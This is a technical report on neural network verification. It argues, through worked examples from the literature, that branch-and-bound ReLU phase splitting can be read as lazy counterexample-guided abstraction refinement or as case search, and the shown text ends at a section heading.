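# Branch-and-bound splitting in neural network verification as abstraction refinement

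## How a verifier bounds a ReLU network and what it does when the bound is too weak

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot establish this, because it covers only the inputs somebody tried, and a network can fail on others. For example, a change to an image too small for a person to notice sometimes changes the label a classifier assigns. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a requirement and tries either to prove that no allowed input breaks the requirement or to find one that does. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers and to networks for airborne collision avoidance, mostly ones far smaller than the networks in everyday use.

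Most verifiers work on ReLU networks, which alternate between linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU then takes each resulting value z and outputs max(z, 0). It has two phases: active, when z is at least 0 and the output is z, and inactive, when z is below 0 and the output is 0. These networks are difficult to verify because the phases are not known in advance.

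A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and an output property that must hold for all of them. In a typical robustness query, the allowed inputs are all images whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a small ε, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce all such queries to one form. They append the property to the network as extra layers, giving a single output f that is positive exactly when the property holds. Verification then means determining whether the minimum of f over the allowed inputs is positive.

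Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete in general, so verifiers start with a provable lower bound, which is easier to compute. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If it is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be loose.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead calls a verifier complete if it gives a definite yes or no when given enough time. This is what people usually mean by "a complete verifier", and they take soundness for granted. The field gives soundness more weight than completeness. Under the scoring rules reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP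 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150.

Soundness proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order and precision of operations matter. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound them correctly. A property proved for the mathematical model may therefore not hold for the deployed network. This problem can stay in the background here because how to split a query is a question about the real-valued network.

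### The triangle relaxation

A very small network is enough to show a bound failing. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to take any value in [−1, 1], and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property is y ≤ 2.5 (in the form above, f = 2.5 − y, so an upper bound on y gives a lower bound on f). We call the two ReLUs the sum neuron and the difference neuron. Here y is a convex function of the inputs, so it reaches its maximum over the square at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the maximum is 2 and the property holds with a margin of 0.5. This shortcut doesn't work for deeper networks with weights of both signs, which are not convex in general, so we use the example to show what a general-purpose verifier does.

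The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which bounds each operation's output using only the ranges of its inputs. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU's output lies in [0, 2], and y is at most 4. This bound is far too weak because it adds two maxima that cannot occur together, since x1 + x2 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

The intervals still show which neurons can make the bound loose. Let l and u be sound lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input z, and let a be its output. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and a = 0. In both cases the verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function without losing precision. If l < 0 < u, the bounds allow both phases and the neuron is unstable. Both neurons in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2.

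For an unstable neuron the verifier uses a relaxation: a set of linear constraints that contains every true behaviour and some false ones. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced the one that has become standard. Over the range from l to u, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing that bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners. Two of its sides give the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The third side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u − l. Its slope is u/(u − l), it passes through zero at z = l, and so

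a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it everywhere between. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows up to −ul/(u − l). Narrower bounds make a smaller triangle, so verifiers put a lot of effort into tightening l and u. Bunel and colleagues point out that Reluplex, an earlier verifier, used a looser relaxation with the same two lower sides but with the flat ceiling a ≤ u in place of the slanted line. On the example, that relaxation would give y ≤ 4, the same bound as intervals.

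With l = −2 and u = 2, the slanted line is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Putting it in for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, x1 is at most 1, and the bound is y ≤ 3. This beats 4, but the property needs 2.5.

Substituting lines for ReLUs in this way is called bound propagation, and it works the same way in a network of any depth. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the verifier works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with an upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight in the expression so far, until only the inputs remain. It finds l and u for a hidden neuron in the same way, treating that neuron as the output. For the lower line it may use a ≥ αz with any α between 0 and 1, since every such line is sound, and it can tune the α values by gradient descent to improve the bound. Alternatively, the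 verifier can give all the triangles to a linear programming solver, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, but this is usually much slower. In the example both methods give 3, the best bound that separate triangles can give, because only the upper lines matter.

### A counterexample that is not one

When a bound is too weak to prove the property, there is a point at which the relaxed network violates it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) observes that finding this point takes almost no computation with bound propagation. The bound is a linear function of the inputs, so setting each input to one end of its range, according to the sign of its coefficient, gives the worst point. In the bound x1 + 2, the coefficient of x1 is positive, so x1 = 1. The coefficient of x2 is zero,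 so either end will do. The paper's rule picks the lower end, which gives (1, −1).

At (1, −1), the relaxed value is 3, which violates the property. The real network outputs ReLU(0) + ReLU(2) = 2 there, which satisfies it. A point that violates the property in the abstraction but not in the real network is a spurious counterexample. The table compares (1, −1) with some other points; "relaxed" is the largest value the triangle allows.

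| Input (x1, x2) | Sum neuron, relaxed / true | Difference neuron, relaxed / true | y, relaxed / true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

At (1, −1), the whole error comes from the sum neuron, whose input is 0, where the triangle is tallest. At (1, 1) it comes from the difference neuron, and at (1, 0) the two neurons contribute equally. All three points are equally bad for the proof, so the choice of (1, −1) depends partly on a tie-break. The error is larger at the origin, 2 instead of 1, but it doesn't hurt the proof because the relaxed value there is 2, which is within the limit.

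The error arises because each triangle covers one neuron in isolation. The sum neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, and its true outputs at those ends average 1. An input of 0 is halfway between them, so the triangle must allow an output of 1 there. But on the right-hand edge of the square, x1 = 1, so x1 + x2 is never below 0. Both neurons are active on that edge and y is exactly 2, which constraints on a single neuron cannot express.

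One remedy would be to relax several neurons together. This would work in this example. A linear function reaches its maximum over the smallest convex region around a set at a point in the set itself, so using that region for the joint behaviour of both neurons gives y ≤ 2. But the remedy does not work in general. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that convex relaxations remain incomplete even when they capture every neuron in a layer, or in any fixed number of consecutive layers, as tightly as possible.

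In the simplest case from Mao and colleagues, the first layers of a small network map a square of inputs onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose smallest value on that shape is 1. Any convex region that contains both spikes also contains the midpoint between their tips, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A convex relaxation that works layer by layer therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however tight it is at each layer, and Mao and colleagues construct networks for which the error is arbitrarily large. They also show that this error can be avoided by rewriting the network with extra neurons, or by dividing the input set into convex pieces and bounding each separately. In practice, complete verifiers mostly rely on dividing the problem.

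### Branch and bound, and CEGAR

Branch and bound is a general method from optimisation, dating from 1960. It bounds a problem, splits it into cases when the bound is too weak, and repeats on each case. Bunel and colleagues showed that several existing verifiers, Reluplex and Ehlers's tool Planet among them, were special cases of it. For a yes-or-no verification query it comes down to this:

1. Put the original query on a list of open subproblems.
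2. If the list is empty, report that the property holds. Otherwise take a subproblem off it and compute a sound bound on the output.
3. If the bound proves the property for this subproblem, discard it and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, look for an input in the subproblem at which the real network violates the property. If one turns up, report it and stop.
5. Otherwise, split the subproblem into cases that together cover it, add them to the list and return to step 2.

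A subproblem is the query restricted to the cases fixed so far, and the subproblems form a tree with the original query at its root. Verifiers make the cut in step 5 in one of two ways. An input split divides the input region, for instance into x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0. A phase split makes an unstable neuron active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, which replaces its triangle with an exact line in both. A branching heuristic picks the neuron, and a poor choice can greatly increase the amount of computation. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

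The other loop comes from model checking, which automatically analyses hardware designs and programs by exploring the states they can reach. Real systems have too many states to explore, so engineers check an abstraction, a coarser model that has every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the choice of abstraction in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to check is that it always turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" can follow "go", and the abstract light can stay on "go" for ever. This counterexample is spurious because the real light cannot behave that way.

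Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, removes such errors as it meets them:

1. Build an initial abstraction that contains every behaviour of the real system.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it holds in the real system; report this and stop.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample that the check produced and test it against the real system. If it is genuine, report it and stop.
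4. If it is spurious, make the abstraction more precise in such a way that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

For the traffic light, step 4 separates green from yellow again. In larger systems, a given counterexample can be eliminated in many ways, and the best one leaves the model as coarse as possible. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so they use a fast approximation. With it, they found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches after three refinements. Two existing checkers had been unable to handle the design.

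### Why splitting comes to an end

With phase splits, the list in step 5 of branch and bound must eventually empty. Suppose N neurons are unstable at the start. Each phase split permanently fixes one of them, so no path down the tree contains more than N splits, and the tree has at most 2^N leaves. At a leaf where every phase is fixed, no ReLU is left to relax. The network is then a single linear function on a region defined by linear inequalities, so the remaining problem is a linear program, as Ehlers noted. A solver either finds the exact optimum or proves that no input produces that combination of phases. The running example has N = 2, so there are at most four fully fixed cases, and y is at most 2 in each. Input splits have no such limit, since an interval can be halved forever.

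Even after splitting every neuron, a verifier can fail to prove a true property if it does not solve each fully fixed case exactly. Xu and colleagues found that earlier work had usually taken completeness for granted, and they give a small counterexample. Let f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], computed by two separate neurons with the same input. Since f is always 0, the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. In the two where the phases agree, plain bound propagation finds f = 0. In the two where they disagree, it finds f = x or f = −x, ranging over [−1, 1], and reports a lower bound of −1. No input belongs to those two cases, because x cannot be negative and non-negative at once. But plain bound propagation uses a split only to replace the ReLU with a line and drops the accompanying inequality, so it cannot detect that these cases are empty. With no neurons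 left to split, the verifier cannot prove the property.

A linear program keeps the inequalities and rules out the empty cases. Xu and colleagues prove that checking the fully fixed cases this way is enough to restore completeness, so their verifier can use fast bounds most of the time and run the slower linear program only on fully fixed cases that those bounds can't settle.

Termination in this sense does not imply a practical running time. Swisa and Katz (2025) note in *Learning to Split* that the 2^N phase patterns are too many to enumerate, and that verifiers depend on discarding large parts of the tree early. Fixing one neuron also narrows the bounds on others, some of which then have only one possible phase and never need a split. If all 3,172 ReLUs in the smallest image classifier tested by Xu and colleagues were unstable, the number of patterns would have 955 digits. Their verifier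 needed far fewer branches, averaging 2,589 for the queries they classed as easy and 96,755 for the hard ones, although 13% of the hard queries were still unresolved after an hour.

Some recent papers on branch and bound use terms from CEGAR. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits a problem when its counterexample is spurious, and selects neurons to "maximize the refinement". Li and colleagues go further and argue that branch and bound should be rebuilt as a CEGAR loop in which the spurious counterexample determines the split.

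The dispute is over whether a phase split is a step of abstraction refinement, one that adds a single yes-or-no fact about the network in the part of the problem where the proof failed. One opposing view is that branch and bound is simply a search through cases. Another is that abstraction should make the network smaller by merging its neurons.

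## The case that each split is a lazy refinement step

The basic CEGAR loop repeats a lot of work because it rechecks the whole system after each refinement, even if only a small part needed more detail. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) avoids this for computer programs by refining the abstraction only where the proof failed and keeping the rest. A verifier that splits one subproblem and leaves the others alone works in much the same way. The case for treating splits as refinement steps starts from this similarity.

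### A program with a lock

An abstraction in this method consists of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the program's state, such as `x = 0`. At each point in the program, the checker records what it has established about the truth of these predicates and discards all other information about the variables.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a short C function that uses a lock. The function must never take the lock when it already holds it, and must never release it when it doesn't. Its main loop works as follows:

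- Line 2: take the lock and copy `new` into `old`.
- Line 3: either continue to line 4 or jump to line 5.
- Line 4: release the lock and add 1 to `new`.
- Line 5: if `new` and `old` differ, return to line 2.
- Line 6: release the lock and finish.

The function obeys the rule. If it skips line 4, `new` still equals `old` at line 5, so it goes on to line 6 and releases a lock that it holds. If it runs line 4, the lock is free and `new` is one larger than `old`, so it returns to line 2 and takes the lock again.

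The checker begins by tracking only whether the lock is free. It searches forward and reaches line 5 from line 4 with the lock free. It has no information about `new` and `old`, so it must allow for them being equal, and it continues to line 6, which releases the lock. Releasing a free lock is an error, so the path through lines 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is an abstract counterexample.

The checker works backwards from the error to test whether a real run could take this path. At each line, it computes what must be true for the rest of the path to end in the error.

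| Before line | Forward search knows | Error requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | lock free | lock free and `new` + 1 = `new` |
| 3 | lock held | lock held and `new` + 1 = `old` |
| 4 | lock held | lock held and `new` + 1 = `old` |
| 5 | lock free | lock free and `new` = `old` |
| 6 | lock free | lock free |

The two columns are compatible from line 6 upwards until line 2, where the error would require a number to equal itself plus one, so the counterexample is spurious. Henzinger and colleagues call the place where the contradiction appears the pivot. A theorem prover proves the contradiction, and the checker extracts a new predicate to track, `new = old`, from the proof.

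So far this is ordinary CEGAR, except that the checker adds the new predicate only from the pivot onwards. It resumes the search at line 2, and after that line `new = old` is true. If the program then runs line 4, the predicate becomes false, so the program cannot reach line 6 and must return to line 2 with the lock free. The checker has already explored line 2 with the lock free, so it stops there. It handles loops the same way. If the program skips line 4, the predicate stays true and the program reaches line 6 holding the lock.

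The function also has an optional opening block, which takes and releases the lock in its own loop and records in the variable `got_lock` whether it took the lock. The search finds another spurious counterexample there, and the predicate `got_lock = 0` removes it. The checker tracks `got_lock = 0` only in that block and `new = old` only in the main loop, so no single list of predicates applies throughout the complete proof. The checker never reopens the finished proof for the main loop.

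Beyer and Löwe (2012), in *Explicit-Value Analysis Based on CEGAR and Interpolation*, reduce lazy abstraction to two ideas. The checker adds abstract states to its tree only as the search reaches them, and refines them only where necessary to eliminate a spurious path.

### The same steps in a network

For a network, the natural predicates are statements about phases. Let z_j(x) be the value that enters ReLU number j when the real network runs on input x. The predicate is

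p_j(x) = [z_j(x) ≥ 0],

which is true when the neuron is active and false when it is inactive. An abstract state is a partial phase assignment: a list of some neurons with a phase for each. It stands for all the allowed inputs on which the real network has those phases. If D₀ is the set of allowed inputs, this is

D = D₀ ∩ {x : z_j(x) ≥ 0 for each j listed as active} ∩ {x : z_j(x) < 0 for each j listed as inactive}.

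At the root of the search tree the list is empty and D is all of D₀.

The running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how the proof proceeds. The property is y ≤ 2.5, but at the root the verifier could prove only y ≤ 3. The spurious counterexample was (1, −1), where the sum neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2), caused all the error. Suppose the verifier splits that neuron.

On the inactive side, the sum neuron outputs 0. Only the difference neuron still needs its triangle relaxation, so y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This bound proves the property on that side, and the verifier closes the branch.

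On the active side the sum neuron outputs x1 + x2, and the bound becomes

y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.

This bound reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the proof fails again, with a spurious counterexample whose error comes from the difference neuron. The verifier splits that neuron, but only in this branch. If the neuron is inactive, y = x1 + x2, and if it is active, y = 2x1, so y cannot exceed 2 in either case.

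```
no phases fixed: bound 3
├─ sum inactive: bound 2, closed
└─ sum active: bound 3
   ├─ difference inactive: bound 2, closed
   └─ difference active: bound 2, closed
```

The tree has three leaves, although two neurons have four combinations of phases. The predicate for the difference neuron appears only where the sum neuron is active, just as `got_lock = 0` appears only in the opening block of the C function.

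Lazy refinement saves no computation in a problem this small. The verifier computes five bounds, two of which fail, whereas bounding the four combinations directly would take only four. But in a network with 100 unstable neurons, closing a branch after 10 splits handles 2^90 combinations at once.

The first split also removes the counterexample that prompted it, as a CEGAR step should, because the relaxed value at (1, −1) falls from 3 to 2 on both sides. Not every split does this. If the verifier had split the difference neuron first, the bound on its active side would have been 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1, which is still 3 at (1, −1). That split would have made the model more precise without removing the counterexample, and the finished tree would still have had three leaves.

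### How much of this is in print

Much of the correspondence already appears in pieces across papers on verifiers. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) states it most exactly. The paper studies the order in which a verifier should visit subproblems, and it defines a subproblem as a conjunction of statements of the form "the input of ReLU i is at least 0" or "the input of ReLU i is below 0", with at most one statement per neuron. One conjunction refines another if it contains all of the other's statements and at least one more. For example, "sum active, difference inactive" refines "sum active".

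This definition orders the lists of phases and guarantees that a longer list stands for no more inputs than a shorter one, but it doesn't guarantee a better bound. Zhang and colleagues assume separately that their verifier is monotone, meaning that a smaller set of outputs always gets a smaller over-approximation. Plain bound propagation can violate this. In Xu and colleagues' example, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1] and two separate neurons. Before any split, the bounds a ≥ x/2 for the first neuron and a ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the second give f ≥ −0.5. When the first neuron is made inactive, if the verifier replaces it with 0 and drops the inequality x < 0, the best it can prove is f ≥ −(x + 1)/2, which falls to −1 at x = 1. The active side also gives −1, so both bounds are worse than the one before the split.

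Keeping the inequality fixes this, because x is then at most 0 on the inactive side and at least 0 on the active side, and neither bound drops below −0.5. If the verifier also uses the inequality to update the range of the second neuron, the bound is exactly 0 on both sides. A phase split therefore counts as refinement only if the verifier uses the new predicate as a constraint, or at least keeps the parent's bound when the child's is worse.

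Other papers use the vocabulary of refinement without defining an order. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, for example, has a section headed "BaB for Abstraction Refinement" that presents ordinary phase splits as a way of refining the approximation. The paper's method compares two runs of one network on nearby inputs, and it splits on whether the difference Δ between the two values entering the same ReLU is positive or negative. If Δ is positive, the difference between the ReLU's two outputs lies between 0 and Δ. This range is tighter than before, but the verifier still has only an approximation even after splitting every such difference, so the method is incomplete. These splits are therefore useful only because they tighten an abstraction, which is good evidence for the refinement reading, although they use a different kind of predicate from an ordinary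 phase.

Li and colleagues distinguish two families of abstraction refinement for networks. Structural methods simplify the network itself, for example by grouping neurons. Dataflow methods keep every neuron and approximate the numbers that pass through the network. Li and colleagues place existing branch-and-bound verifiers in this second family. They give the set D above as the meaning of a subproblem, and they label the steps of their own algorithm abstraction, safety check, counterexample validation and refinement. They count ordinary branch and bound as refinement but not as CEGAR, because its branching heuristics do not use the counterexample.

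Tool builders have described splitting as refinement for some time. *nnenum* (2021) describes Stanley Bak's verifier of the same name as combining fast abstractions with "refinement through ReLU splitting" when a proof fails. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) says that another tool, PeregriNN, uses the solution of a linear program to guide which ReLUs it fixes during abstraction refinement. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), which is mainly about reusing failed combinations of phases, also describes each split as refining the original query.

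The *nnenum* paper reports that applying the classic refinement process directly to networks made the verifier slower, because over-approximation errors build up as the analysis proceeds. The tool beat every other entrant on the collision-avoidance networks in the 2020 competition, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but Bak attributes this to optimisations of the process. So even if splitting is refinement, following the classic process does not by itself make a verifier faster.

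*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes the verifier Reluplex as splitting a "ReLU" predicate lazily, but this should not count as evidence that each split is a lazy refinement step, because "predicate" and "lazily" mean something different in lazy abstraction. In Reluplex, the predicate relates a neuron's input to its output, and "lazily" means that the solver postpones considering the two phases as separate cases for as long as it can. This idea comes from satisfiability solving rather than from lazy abstraction.

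The table sets out the correspondence and who states the network side of it.

| Lazy abstraction | Phase splitting | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| predicate, such as `new = old` | z_j(x) ≥ 0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| abstract state | partial phase assignment | Zhang and colleagues |
| program states it stands for | inputs with those phases | Li and colleagues |
| abstract counterexample | point where the relaxed network violates the property | Li and colleagues |
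| finished part of the proof | closed branch | Li and colleagues |
| new predicate from the pivot onwards | split of the failed subproblem only | reconstruction |
| different predicates in different parts | different neurons split in different branches | reconstruction |

The last two rows make the refinement lazy. They follow directly from how branch and bound works, but the comparison with Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm is a reconstruction.

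### Satisfiability solvers as a precedent

Researchers have already proved a result of this kind for a simpler problem, satisfiability (SAT), which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. DPLL, a 1962 SAT algorithm named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, alternates between deduction and splitting. Its deduction step, unit propagation, finds a clause in which every option but one is already false, sets the remaining option to true, and repeats until nothing changes.

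D'Silva, Haller and Kroening show in *Satisfiability Solvers are Static Analysers* that unit propagation is a form of abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on descriptions of sets of values instead of on individual values. In unit propagation, the description is a partial assignment, which marks each variable as true, false or unknown. They prove that unit propagation computes a greatest fixed point over such assignments. It starts with every variable unknown and adds forced values until no rule adds another. The result is sound but often too coarse to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

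Their example is the formula

(¬p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (p ∨ q).

No choice of p and q satisfies the formula, but unit propagation can't assign either variable, because every clause has two unassigned literals. DPLL therefore splits on p. If p is true, the first clause forces q to be true and the third forces it to be false. If p is false, the second and fourth clauses conflict in the same way. Both cases end in a contradiction, which proves that the formula has no solution. In D'Silva and colleagues' terms, DPLL has refined the analysis by computing two fixed points instead of one.

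A split can also be expressed as a change to the program being analysed. Splitting the analysis of a program P on a condition p amounts to analysing "if p then P, else P". Both branches run P, so the new program behaves exactly like P, but the analysis must now consider the two cases separately and can assume p in the first and not-p in the second.

A phase split has the same structure, with a partial phase assignment in place of the partial truth assignment and bound propagation in place of unit propagation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes bound propagation as computing over-approximations under a partial assignment, which is close to D'Silva and colleagues' account of deduction. Fixing one phase can force others, much as setting p forces q.

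The parallel has not yet been proved for networks. D'Silva and colleagues treat formulas whose variables are only true or false, and conjecture that solvers for richer theories have similar descriptions. *Abstract Satisfaction* (2014) extends the framework to several of these solvers, including procedures for equality and for weak forms of arithmetic. A similar account of ReLU verifiers would have to cover the linear bounds as well as the phases, and that step is this report's own reconstruction.

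D'Silva and colleagues also say that refinement in SAT solvers is "very different" from CEGAR. Each round of CEGAR builds a new abstraction with new rules for computing in it, while a SAT solver uses the same domain, partial assignments, throughout and gains precision by running the same analysis under more assumptions. This is a reasonable objection to likening splitting to the original CEGAR loop, but it is weaker against lazy abstraction. Henzinger and colleagues attach the list of tracked predicates to each abstract state, so adding a predicate changes the precision of those states but leaves the overall framework in place. A phase split falls between the two, because the verifier recomputes its triangles for each subproblem but always by the same formula.

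### Predicates are not enough

The comparison with predicates becomes problematic when we consider what information the verifier keeps. Suppose that, after the first layer of the running example, it kept only the truth values of the two predicates. If both neurons are inactive, y is 0 and the property holds. In each of the other three cases, at least one ReLU outputs a non-negative number of unknown size, so y has no upper bound. Even with both neurons split in every branch, the truth values alone would prove the property in only one of the four cases.

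To complete the proof with predicates alone, the verifier would also need some about size. It would be enough to have z_s ≤ 2, z_d ≤ 2 and z_s + z_d ≤ 2, where z_s and z_d are the inputs of the sum and difference neurons. A real verifier gets the equivalent information from bound propagation, which carries linear bounds alongside the phases, rather than by looking for such predicates. Most of the proof in the example comes from those bounds.

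Lazy abstraction and phase splitting also differ in how they handle a new predicate. In *Lazy Abstraction*, an abstract state has two components: a set of predicates to track and a formula describing what the checker knows about them. Refinement typically enlarges the set and leaves the formula unchanged. At the pivot in the lock example, the checker starts tracking `new = old` without assuming that it is true or false. The next instruction, which copies `new` into `old`, makes it true. Nothing comparable settles the phase of an unstable neuron, whose bounds allow both phases, so the verifier has to assume each in turn. *Lazy Abstraction* does mention repeatedly dividing the states according to the tracked predicates, but as an alternative way of computing a more precise abstraction. A phase split combines two operations that the paper keeps separate, adding a predicate and dividing the cases.

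Trace partitioning, a technique from program analysis, is a closer match. *Abstract Interpretation of Temporal Safety Effects of Higher Order Programs* (2024) explains it with a program in which a variable z becomes 1 on one branch of an if-statement and −1 on the other. An analysis that describes values by convex sets must merge the branches afterwards. Any convex set containing −1 and 1 also contains 0, so the analysis has to allow for z = 0, which never happens. Trace partitioning avoids this merging by analysing the rest of the program separately for each branch.

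A ReLU is an if-statement with one branch for each phase. A convex analysis that merges the two branches produces exactly the triangle relaxation, and a phase split keeps them separate. D'Silva and colleagues similarly describe DPLL as a procedure that discovers a trace partition while it runs.

On this account, the verifier uses a numeric abstract domain, such as linear bounds, and partitions the inputs into pieces on which that domain is precise enough. The predicates p_j mark the borders between the pieces. This account also covers input splits, which fit the phase-predicate account poorly because a cut such as x1 ≥ 0 does not directly fix any neuron's phase. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats both kinds of split as ways to reduce over-approximation. It calls cuts to the input region "interval refinement" and cuts by activation status "constraint refinement",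 and notes that both produce sets of the same type as the original.

Refinement can still be lazy when it relies mainly on numeric values. Beyer and Löwe adapted lazy abstraction from predicates to an analysis that tracks the actual values of program variables, where refinement means adding a variable to the tracked list. In their example, a program increases a counter in a loop and reaches an error only if a separate variable, `flag`, is positive. An analysis that tracks every variable keeps unrolling the loop because the counter changes on each iteration. The lazy version uses a spurious path to determine that it needs to track only `flag`, which is always 0, and finishes quickly.

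*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) comes closer to this for neural networks. Its verifier splits the input region with a hyperplane and chooses an abstract domain separately for each part, so both the regions and the domains can vary across the input space. In one of the paper's illustrations, the proof succeeds in one part and fails in the other, as it does after the first split in the running example.

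Most branch-and-bound verifiers keep the domain fixed and change only the region or the phases. D'Silva and colleagues consider a fixed domain crucial to the speed of SAT solvers, because programmers can heavily optimise it. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) provides an example for networks. Ordinary tools repeat calculations that depend only on the network's architecture each time they bound a new piece of the input region. The tool Scepter instead specialises its code to the network once and reuses it for every piece. The paper compared Scepter with auto_LiRPA, an existing bound-propagation library, using the same splitting procedure and search settings for both. The benchmarks included 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. Scepter computed bounds faster, so it proved properties that auto_LiRPA left unresolved and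 finished sooner on those that both proved.

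## The case that branch and bound is search

Building a branch-and-bound verifier did not require the idea of refinement. The method came to neural network verification from integer programming and satisfiability solving, where a split is a choice between cases. On this view, a verifier approximates the network only when it computes a bound, and it uses the tree just to work through the cases.

### Splits as integer variables

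Bunel and colleagues start by rewriting each ReLU without its max. Take a neuron with input z, output a and bounds l < 0 < u. They add a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. So δ is the neuron's phase, and the whole query becomes a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

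The standard way to solve such a program is to let each δ take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program, and branch on a variable that comes out fractional. This relaxation turns out to be the triangle. The third constraint gives δ ≥ a/u and the fourth gives δ ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l). Some δ can satisfy both only if a/u ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l), which rearranges to

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

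the slanted side of the triangle. Nobody had to set out to abstract anything to get there.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the relaxed maximum of 3 at (1, −1) requires δ = 1/2 for the sum neuron and δ = 1 for the difference neuron. Only the sum neuron has a fractional δ, and it caused all the error at that point. This fractional solution is the spurious counterexample of the refinement reading. An integer-programming solver that branches on the sum neuron's δ gets the same tree as before, with the same bounds.

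Bunel and colleagues describe a branch-and-bound verifier in terms of three components: a search strategy that picks the next subproblem, a branching rule that divides it, and a bounding method. Earlier verifiers differ mainly in their branching rules and bounding methods.

| Verifier | What it splits | How it bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReluVal | input region | linear expressions passed through the layers |
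| Neurify | ReLU phases | linear programming |
| Reluplex | ReLU phases | relaxation with a flat ceiling |
| Planet | ReLU phases | triangle relaxation |

None of the four gives priority to any open subproblem. Describing the tools this way let Bunel and colleagues recombine their parts, and some of the new combinations ran almost a hundred times faster than the previous best. This practical result did not depend on model checking.

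### Splits as decisions in a satisfiability solver

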